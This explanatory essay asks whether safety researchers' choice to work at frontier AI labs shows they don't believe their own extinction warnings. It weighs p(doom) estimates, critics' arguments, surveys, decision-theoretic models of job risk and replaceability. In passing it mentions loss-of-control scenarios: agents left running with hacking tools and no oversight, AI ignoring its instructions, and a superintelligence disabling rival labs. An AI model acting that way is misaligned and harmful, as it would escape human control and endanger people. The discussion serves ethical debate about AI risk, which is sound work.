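# Does Working at an AI Lab Show That Safety Researchers Don't Expect Catastrophe?

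## The charge, and what lab staff say they believe

The few companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. Some of their employees say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably grave and permanent loss of human control. Some of these employees do safety research, which aims to make AI systems less dangerous. They test models, build safeguards and study alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Others do capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. All of them are paid by companies that build the technology they warn about, and critics doubt that anyone who really feared extinction would take the job.

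The argument reached a wide public in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, two researchers still at the company backed Coxon on X, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads work on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, said that AI developers in general share the fear, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks added that many of them "desperately want to slow down" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

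Hubinger's 10% is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. The slang for a credence in catastrophe is "p(doom)". No formula produces these numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer them are reporting a gut feeling. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The figures also refer to different events. Hubinger's is for everyone dying within ten years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include many other outcomes.

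Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely, so Hubinger may well not "expect" catastrophe in the everyday sense of the word. The dispute is about whether the real estimate is anywhere near the stated one, and whether a 10% risk is already too high to justify working at a lab.

### Disbelief and hypocrisy

Critics accuse lab staff who warn of catastrophe either of really thinking it very unlikely (disbelief) or of believing their warnings and acting against them (hypocrisy). Both charges start from the fact that these people warn about AI while helping to develop it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, among executives, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned a chance of catastrophe of about 10 to 25% and have kept developing AI without slowing down.

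People often accuse safety researchers of disbelief and hypocrisy together, but nobody can be guilty of both over the same warning, because a hypocrite must believe the warning. If Hubinger could prove that the 10% estimate is sincere, the charge of disbelief would fail and the charge of hypocrisy would get stronger.

A careful critic can still argue that either the staff don't mean what they say or they are doing something indefensible. That argument is consistent, but it overlooks the possibility that someone might believe the warning and have a good enough reason to take the job anyway. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* takes this view. It describes the September exchange as exposing "not hypocrisy but a trap": everyone involved seems to think the risk is real, and nobody thinks that stopping alone would remove it.

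### What the critics think is going on

In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) gives three reasons a company might want people to fear its product. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone is surely powerful enough to replace much of a workforce, so the warning also advertises the product. The warning can also frighten governments into passing rules that only rich incumbents can meet. Finally, it draws attention away from harms that AI companies already cause, such as privacy violations and the exploitation of workers.

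LaBossiere suspects that the talk of extinction is a rhetorical move, but doesn't go as far as accusing lab staff of not believing it. The staff may be lying, right, or sincerely mistaken, and in the last two cases LaBossiere wants someone to stop them. If a neighbour insists that a project in the house could blow up the whole neighbourhood, and keeps working on it, the other residents should step in unless they're sure the neighbour is wrong.

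The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions lie beyond ordinary comprehension. Ball adds that the companies did this so well "that they now seem to believe this myth themselves." This is an accusation of self-deception, which doesn't support the charge of disbelief because it treats the companies' warnings as sincere.

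Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also believes the staff mean what they say. Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the real worry is a narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, with hacking tools attached, guardrails removed and nobody watching, sometimes for days. Newport argues that the labs could stop building these systems with almost no loss of projected revenue. Newport therefore looks for a motive other than money, and guesses that it is a "technological salvation ideology" in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

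In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport adds that the labs have no idea how to build superintelligence. He argues that the belief still does damage, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about what they break on the way. Newport gives no figures for the revenue claim. The "fairy tale" label is also hard to reconcile with the leaps in autonomy, and in AI's contribution to AI research, that Axios describes over the past year. Neither objection bears on whether the staff are sincere, and on Newport's account they are.

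Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes its case in the title. This is close to a pure charge of hypocrisy, which works only if lab staff sincerely believe their product could wipe out humanity.

### Does marketing explain the warnings?

Of these explanations, only the marketing one supports the charge of disbelief, and outsiders can check what it implies. If companies made up the fear to sell products, it should have appeared when they had products to sell.

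Warnings that AI could kill everyone predate OpenAI, which opened in 2015, and Anthropic, which opened in 2021. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central early figure in AI safety, has published papers since at least 2008 saying that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Goedecke dates the term p(doom) to around 2010. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In the transcript at openparliament.ca, Krueger calls the idea that the warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", but grants that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate and that a desire for "tons of money" is among the industry's motives.

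Goedecke's account is useful evidence because Goedecke doesn't share the belief and ultimately finds it too silly to accept. But the argument shows less than it seems to. Goedecke defines "AI researcher" in a footnote as someone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone, which makes it true by definition that AI researchers believe in the risk. A long paper trail is also evidence only about the people who left it, and an employee who joined a lab last year may simply have picked up the local way of talking. The history shows that no marketing department invented the fear, but it can't show who at the labs holds it now.

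Until late 2025, AI companies' public statements also didn't fit the claim that fear sells AI. If it did, we would expect more warnings as the companies grew, and warnings from every company selling AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the statements company by company. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 spoke of "lights out for all of us". By 2025 he was writing that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable", and telling Congress that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Opposing that requirement fits poorly with wanting regulation to keep competitors out.

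Meta gains as much from hype as its rivals do, yet the institute found that Meta's leaders rarely raised extreme risks. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, called such concerns "complete B.S." Within Google, the heads of Google DeepMind discussed the danger regularly, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. This suggests that commercial pressure makes leaders less likely to voice such warnings.

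The pattern is now less clear. Days before the Anthropic posts, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase, and Axios describes the companies as practically begging for regulation or a global pause. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A cynic can also explain Altman's record by saying that he raised the alarm when his young company needed attention and dropped it once it got in the way. Meta may keep quiet because it expects to lose from regulation, in which case its silence is evidence against the advertising theory but not the regulatory one.

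The marketing story is hardest to reconcile with what Hubinger wrote. A company selling both power and responsibility wants customers to hear that its product is powerful and that its safety team has the risks under control, but Hubinger told them that there is no plan. Axios reports that many observers took the post for a blunder, and its wording fits that reading better than it fits a marketing campaign. The marketing story is also mostly about companies and their executives, and Altman's motives for speaking are poor evidence of why the head of a research team would speak. Axios reporters talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them increasingly "spooked and concerned". Such private conversations are more direct evidence of belief than a public post is, although readers can't check them.

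### What surveys can add

None of this shows how common the belief is among lab staff. A survey could, but most existing surveys either covered other people or didn't collect probability estimates.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Neither answer is an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Field also compared safety researchers with academics and people in industry. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents averaged 3.57. But there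 were only ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and the 18 industry respondents could have worked at any company.

Sceptics can point to a much larger survey from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. But respondents could name only their top worry, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about fraud or propaganda. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. They collected the answers in June and July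 2024, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the research group AI Impacts asked in its 2023 survey how likely AI is to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part, and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions framed this way promote the idea they are meant to measure. Fortune (2026) set Hubinger's figure beside the group's 2022 survey, in which the typical respondent gave 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. The two figures are less comparable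 than they look, because Hubinger was speaking only of extinction within the next ten years.

Hubinger looks like an outlier compared with a broader panel, but typical of people who work on the problem full time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than extinction. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the median expert put the probability at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, and few people attend one unless they are already worried about the risk.

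The institute's panel includes technical staff at frontier AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), but its summary of these forecasts gives one median for all the experts. A small 2021 survey does report lab staff separately. Rob Bensinger, who described the results in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents from OpenAI gave a mean of about 21% and a median of 26%. Respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism and Bensinger's employer, gave a mean of 80%.

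The OpenAI figures count against the charge of disbelief, because the respondents answered anonymously and had nothing to gain by giving high estimates. But the figures are limited evidence, because few people replied, the question covers more than extinction, nobody gave DeepMind as an employer, and those who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't.

The only evidence of what lab staff believe in 2026 seems to be statements they volunteered, which are not a representative sample. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to say so under a colleague's resignation post, and a frightened one may keep quiet to protect their job. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand them well (quoted in TechSpot, 2026).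 Marks's remark about seniority is also one employee's impression of colleagues, and there are no published figures to check it against.

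## What taking a job can reveal about a person's beliefs

The charge of disbelief treats a researcher's choice of employer as better evidence than anything she says. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Anyone who thought AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone would refuse to work for a company building it.
2. This researcher works for such a company.
3. So she doesn't think AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

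The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes the second, so the argument depends on whether the first is true. Some critics hold an extreme version of that premise. Goedecke describes people who think the staff can't be sincere because a true believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

### Wants and beliefs

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result a "revealed preference". The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that they should abandon this idea, mainly because a choice depends on beliefs as well as wants. Berneman, in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of an investor who buys one stock rather than another. To explain her purchase, we need to know both that she wants larger returns and that she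 expects this stock to deliver them. An investor who wanted to lose money would buy the same stock if she expected it to crash.

Hausman accepts that a choice reveals what someone wants if we already know what she believes. Similarly, if we know what she wants and which options she thinks she has, her choice can reveal what she believes. The argument that a safety researcher's job shows she can't think the danger is real relies on this second inference, with the assumption that she wants herself and everyone else to live. Berneman doubts that even this inference is reliable, because people make mistakes and act on emotion, and an observer who ignores that will credit them with beliefs they don't hold.

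Economists already draw conclusions of this kind from dangerous jobs. According to Econlib, American workers receive about $245 billion a year (in 2004 dollars) in extra pay for risking injury. Suppose lumberjacks demand an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them. A thousand lumberjacks then collect $1 million for one expected death, and economists take that as the value of a life. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes this example, citing the economist Peter Dorman's argument that there is no evidence that workers get higher pay for deadlier jobs. The method is therefore in dispute even for logging, where the deaths can be counted.

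Logging also differs from AI research in a more important way. A lumberjack can avoid the falling trees by turning down the job, but a researcher who turns down Anthropic is still exposed to any catastrophe caused by the AI that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are building.

### The risk she adds

Suppose a researcher has an offer from a frontier lab. Let r₀ be the risk of catastrophe, as she sees it, if she declines, and r₁ the risk if she accepts. Let W be the value she puts on avoiding catastrophe, and b her private gain from the job, including pay, status and interesting work. Declining leaves her with an expected loss of r₀W. Accepting leaves her with an expected loss of r₁W, but she also gets b. She accepts if

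b + W(r₀ − r₁) > 0

The rule uses only the difference between the two risks, so her decision is the same whether joining raises the risk from 20% to 20.001% or from 0.1% to 0.101%.

Suppose, for illustration, that she is entirely selfish and values her own life at $10 million. The job is worth $300,000 to her, and she thinks that joining adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. The added risk costs her $10 million divided by 100,000, or $100, which is far less than the job is worth to her. She therefore accepts, whether she puts r₀ at 20% or at 0.1%. Even if she takes a fifth off the job's value at the 20% estimate, because the money is no use to her if everyone dies, it is still worth $240,000. To turn the job down on selfish grounds, she would have to think that joining raises the chance of extinction by about three percentage points, which is a very large effect for one new employee.

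If the job itself had a 20% chance of killing her, and she would be safe if she turned it down, the expected cost of taking it would be $2 million, far more than the $300,000 she gains. If she still took it, then either she doesn't believe the 20% figure or she values her life at less than $1.5 million. The critics' inference is reasonable in this case, but it fails for the lab job because she faces the 20% risk wherever she works.

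Across 8 billion people, the same 1 in 100,000 risk comes to 80,000 expected deaths. If the selfish researcher valued each of those lives as highly as her own, the cost would be $800 billion, and she would refuse the $300,000 unless she thought joining added less than about four in a trillion to the risk. Accepting a 1 in 100,000 risk for that money shows disregard for other people, not a belief that catastrophe is unlikely. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, whereas the selfish researcher takes the job without asking any of the people she puts at risk.

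Someone who does care about strangers might still take the job, but only if she thinks that joining adds practically nothing to the risk, reduces it, or brings a benefit large enough to outweigh the added risk. So her choice mostly reveals what she believes about her own effect on the world, and she can hold those beliefs while putting the overall risk at 20%.

### When the job is still evidence

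So far we have assumed that the added risk is the same however likely she thinks catastrophe is. That is often unrealistic, because someone who thinks powerful AI is very dangerous will usually also think that speeding it up is very dangerous.

Suppose a researcher expects her work to raise the risk of catastrophe by 1/20,000 of its current level. If she starts from 20%, she adds 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths. If she starts from 0.1%, she adds 1 in 20 million, or 400 expected deaths. If she cares about those deaths, a higher estimate of the risk gives her a stronger reason to refuse the job, so we should expect fewer worried people in such jobs. Taking the job is therefore evidence about what she believes, and we can calculate its strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

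Suppose that half of 200 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and that worried researchers are half as likely as unworried ones to take capabilities jobs. If 20 unworried researchers take such jobs, 10 worried ones do. The probability that someone in a capabilities job is worried is then 10 in 30, or one third, compared with one half for the whole group. Now suppose that worried researchers are three times as likely to take safety jobs. If five unworried researchers take them, 15 worried ones do, and the probability that a safety researcher is worried is 15 in 20, or three quarters.

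The even split is close to survey results. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. Most respondents were academics, though, so the pool of applicants to frontier labs could differ.

The ratios of one half and three are invented, and the result depends on them. To bring the probability that a capabilities researcher is worried down to 5%, worried people would have to take those jobs only one nineteenth as often as everyone else. Perhaps they do, but a critic who treats the job as proof that someone isn't worried needs a reason to think the ratio is that extreme. For safety researchers, the critic's argument requires worried people to be less likely than everyone else to take the job, when we would expect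 them to be more likely.

The job is also only one piece of evidence. Alexander points to a transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who was not then working in the technology industry, debated superintelligence strategy with Yudkowsky and others. A record like that could easily outweigh a twofold shift in the odds based on choice of employer.

### Would someone else do the work?

The risk a researcher adds by taking the job depends on what would happen if she refused it. If the lab would hire someone equally good the next week, her refusal changes very little. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she refused it. Her counterfactual impact is the difference her choice makes after accounting for that replacement.

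In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity doctor called Sophie who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement. He doesn't think this defence covers every job, and he rules out becoming a hit man.

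In 1973, Bernard Williams described a harder case in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family, especially the small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will probably push the research harder.

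George's presence makes the weapons programme slightly less dangerous, so r₁ is lower than r₀ in the decision rule. Under utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, he should obviously take the job.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), readers often misunderstand Williams's objection. He objects to how utilitarianism reaches its answer, and doesn't argue that George must refuse. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do. By "integrity" Williams means something close to wholeness, the ability to act from one's own deepest commitments. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical warfare as soon as doing so would produce more total good, he ends up serving other people's projects instead of acting from his own commitments. A utilitarian can't fix this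 by adding George's distress to the sum, because Williams objects to settling the matter by a sum at all.

A lab employee who says "someone less careful would have my job" is making the same argument as the older chemist. Even if she is right about her replacement, Williams's question of whether she should be the one doing this work remains open. But nobody who heard that George had taken the job would conclude that he thinks chemical weapons are harmless. A critic may answer that George has a family to feed and that few AI researchers are so short of options. That weakens the researchers' excuse for taking the job, but it isn't evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

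Replaceability is also a weaker defence than it sounds. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) is a partial retraction by 80,000 Hours, a career advice group that had helped to popularise the idea. Some skilled posts stay empty if the first choice declines. The best candidate may also be much better at the job than the next one, and so do more harm if the job is harmful. Even if a replacement would have done half the damage, the harm she adds can be large. In the example above, the researcher would be responsible for 40,000 expected deaths instead of 80,000. 80,000 Hours adds that it's wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. The group apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple picture of replaceability, which it had used to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs.

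### Why worried researchers stay

Daniel Eth's *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (2023) collects seven reasons that worried researchers have for continuing their work. He wrote the list to clear up confusion, and he neither defends nor condemns the researchers. Several reasons refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The second column applies the decision rule to each reason.

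| Reason for staying | Does it fit a high credence in catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Her own research isn't risky | Yes. She thinks r₁ is no higher than r₀ |
| AGI is inevitable and will go better if she is involved | Yes. She thinks r₁ is lower than r₀ |
| AGI is far enough away to keep working for now | Only if she expects the catastrophe to be distant |
| She is committed to science for its own sake | Yes. The science is part of b |
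| The benefits of AGI outweigh even the risk of extinction | Yes, until the risk gets too large for the benefits |
| Advancing AI reduces other catastrophic risks by more than it adds | Yes, if she thinks the other risks are large too |
| AGI is worth it even if it causes human extinction | Yes, at any level. Her W is very small |

None of the seven explanations requires her to think catastrophe is very unlikely. The third has lost the most plausibility over time. It could explain why someone stayed in 2023, but it doesn't explain the choice of Hubinger, whose estimate covers only the next ten years.

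The second reason can even reverse the critics' first premise. Goedecke describes researchers who expect the first superintelligence to shut down every rival project, by hacking the other labs or even sending drones against their data centres. If a researcher believes this, and believes she can align the first superintelligence, then the more she fears a badly built one, the harder she should work to build hers before anyone else does.

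People can give reasons that aren't their real ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this complaint about AI researchers in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that when parents ask researchers why they are doing this, the researchers reply that China will otherwise do it first, even though nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began.

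Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a cynical explanation almost identical to the selfish researcher example above. An OpenAI engineer may think that everyone will probably die whatever she does, and that she can earn a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. They see some truth in this. Elon Musk, explaining in June 2025 why he had stopped holding back on AI, said it was happening whether he did it or not, and that "I'd rather be a participant." But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think most people at the labs are motivated by this kind of reasoning.

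Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage chances of catastrophe. The essay compares these researchers with anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted a death rate over a hundred times today's because it looked low next to the rate of surgical complications. People who have got used to a risk can state it accurately and still go to work. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect ordinary optimism. They liken a lab's "20 percent" to a first-time bridge contractor's estimate of the chance of delays, and they think the true danger is far higher. If they are right, lab staff are honestly reporting estimates that are too low.

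In one part of the essay, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to accusing some executives and researchers of disbelief. They distinguish between what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they actually anticipate happening to them. They suspect that some executives and researchers accept the arguments without believing them the way people believe in checking for traffic before crossing a road. For example, they hear no grief or horror in Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which continued, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies".

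They admit that this is a guess about other people's minds, although they spoke to many of the labs' leaders before those leaders started their companies. The guess is also mainly about founders. They argue that anyone who truly grasped the threat in 2015 didn't start an AI company, so the people who did had managed to persuade themselves it would be fine. But a safety researcher who joins in 2026 had no say in whether the company would exist. They infer the missing belief from the tone of what people say. Taking the job can't show whether the belief is missing, because under the decision rule a researcher who deeply feels the 20% and one who merely recites it could both accept the same offer.

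## Reasons for working inside: influence and the "race to the top"

A researcher who worries about catastrophe can defend taking a lab job if she thinks her presence lowers the risk. She may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. Two well-known safety researchers have published their reasons for joining, along with their doubts.

### Carlsmith and Christiano

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.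 The best plan he knows of relies on luck, or on getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time.

He took the job because it suits his skills and because he wanted to see up close what he had written about from a distance. He also thinks that badly written instructions could themselves lead to disaster. But he concedes an important objection to his role, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that.

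Carlsmith believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision to work there depends on whether it does. An employee usually strengthens whatever her institution is already doing, so a job at a harmful institution is usually harmful, but some jobs counteract the harm.

Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that in his published case. One reader replied that the statement reads like a full justification for turning the job down, and that Carlsmith could do more good by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports global limits on AI development, but he argues that a pause would mainly provide time to learn how to make AI safe, so some people should already be working on that.

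Anthropic's communications staff saw the statement before he published it, so the company can't have objected to it much. But a new employee who privately thought the danger was negligible wouldn't have needed to write that his employer might help end humanity.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026 he returned in an oversight role, joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the foundation, he sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and is a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

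Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the risk significantly if it responds well. He said his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

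His committee has the formal power to halt a release, which no ordinary researcher has. But as one person who replied to his announcement pointed out, halting a release does nothing about dangers that arise while a company trains a model or uses it internally. His reasons also don't apply to someone offered a job writing code. Another person who replied called any technical job at OpenAI unethical, because the company would use the work to build more powerful models, but accepted that the board seat was defensible.

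### The case for refusing

When software engineers ask Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, he always says no. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to align it. He includes safety jobs because he thinks most safety work at a lab either helps the company build bigger models or gives it an excuse to. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This safety technique also made chatbots marketable.

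Rogero doubts that insiders can do much good by steering the company or by raising the alarm. New staff have little say. Companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff and can sideline whistleblowers, so an employee probably gets only one chance to raise the alarm and may wait too long for proof that would convince outsiders. He recommends policy work or independent testing organisations instead.

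Recent events at Anthropic fit badly with his view that commercial pressure always wins. Amodei said in November 2026 that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But outsiders can't tell whether worried employees caused these moves or whether they will last.

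*Do you work at an AI lab?* goes further than Rogero and asks everyone at the labs to quit immediately. One person who replied puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50% but still advised staying. They argued that a replacement would probably care far less about the danger, and that those who stayed could one day jointly press their bosses for a pause.

The plan relies on staff recognising the right moment and acting on it, and it may be bad advice. But the person who proposed it thinks extinction is more likely than not, which counts against the claim that safety researchers who work at AI labs don't expect catastrophe.

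A former OpenAI researcher who was disappointed by Christiano's appointment doubted that staff would still speak up after years inside a lab. The researcher wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the writer, to behave in "low-integrity ways".

Other readers asked Christiano about the agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI. He confirmed that it was the standard one and he had never discussed it publicly. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) explains that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Christiano said he no longer holds any OpenAI shares.

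To protect himself, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic in advance that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. He would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He admits that informal pressure could still affect what he says.

A job can also change what someone believes. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. One respondent reported that people at the labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed motivated reasoning and conformity. If this is right, a researcher might join a lab because she is frightened of AI, then become less frightened for bad reasons.

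### How much good must safety work do?

Rogero accepts that labs have produced some valuable safety research, so the disagreement is about whether that research makes up for the speed-up in AI development that comes with it. In an online debate about his argument, one defender of lab work said that raising the labs' chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. A critic asked what would be lost in exchange. Suppose nonprofit researchers, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving the problem. If that person's work at the lab leaves them less time, how far can their chance fall before the work has done more harm than good?

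The critic's answer was 0.0025 percentage points, a quarter of what she gained. We can reproduce it by assuming that the two efforts are independent and that success by either is enough. Let p be the labs' chance and q the nonprofits' chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising the labs' chance by a small amount Δp helps only if the nonprofits fail, so it adds (1 − q)Δp. Lowering the nonprofits' chance by Δq hurts only if the labs fail, so it subtracts (1 − p)Δq. She breaks even when

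Δq / Δp = (1 − q) / (1 − p) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4

If the nonprofits' chance is only 20%, the ratio rises to 1, and she can lower their chance by as much as she raises the labs' and still break even. The answer depends heavily on whether outsiders could solve alignment by themselves. The assumption that either success is enough overstates the nonprofits' value, because a solution only helps if the companies building AI use it.

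The calculation must also include an estimate of how much one person speeds up AI progress. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher increased the field by 1/6,000. If progress speeds up in proportion, a year of that researcher's work brings powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half.

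Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points. Losing an hour and a half of delay would then add about 1 in 300,000 to the risk, or roughly 27,000 expected deaths. Her safety work has to lower the risk by more than that to reduce it overall.

The bar of 1 in 300,000 is for an average conference author, and frontier labs hire people who advance the field far more. If a researcher speeds up progress 100 times as much, her safety work has to lower the risk by 1 in 3,000, which is a lot to ask of one person. A safety researcher will usually speed up progress less than a colleague in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so she has less harm to make up for.

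### Which jobs are easiest to defend?

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at AI labs as "it's complicated", and its recommendations depend mostly on the role. It favours jobs in safety research, some kinds of governance, safety policy, and information security, which includes protecting models from theft. It tells people to avoid most other jobs, including capabilities research, marketing and human resources, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. The group guesses that securing powerful systems is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working on its communications team is not.

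It also tentatively suggests that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up the field, though it calls this very controversial. It says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though such influence can be a bonus.

That guide's last major revision was in August 2024. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got commitments in response. The people in the other two, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI before they did the work that the page praises. Leung is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the widely read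 forecast *AI 2027*.

A safety researcher can therefore defend her job without defending her employer. Someone who makes the models more powerful usually needs a reason to think the company itself makes the world safer. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic has written that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but gave a 25% chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake.

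### How the race to the top is supposed to work

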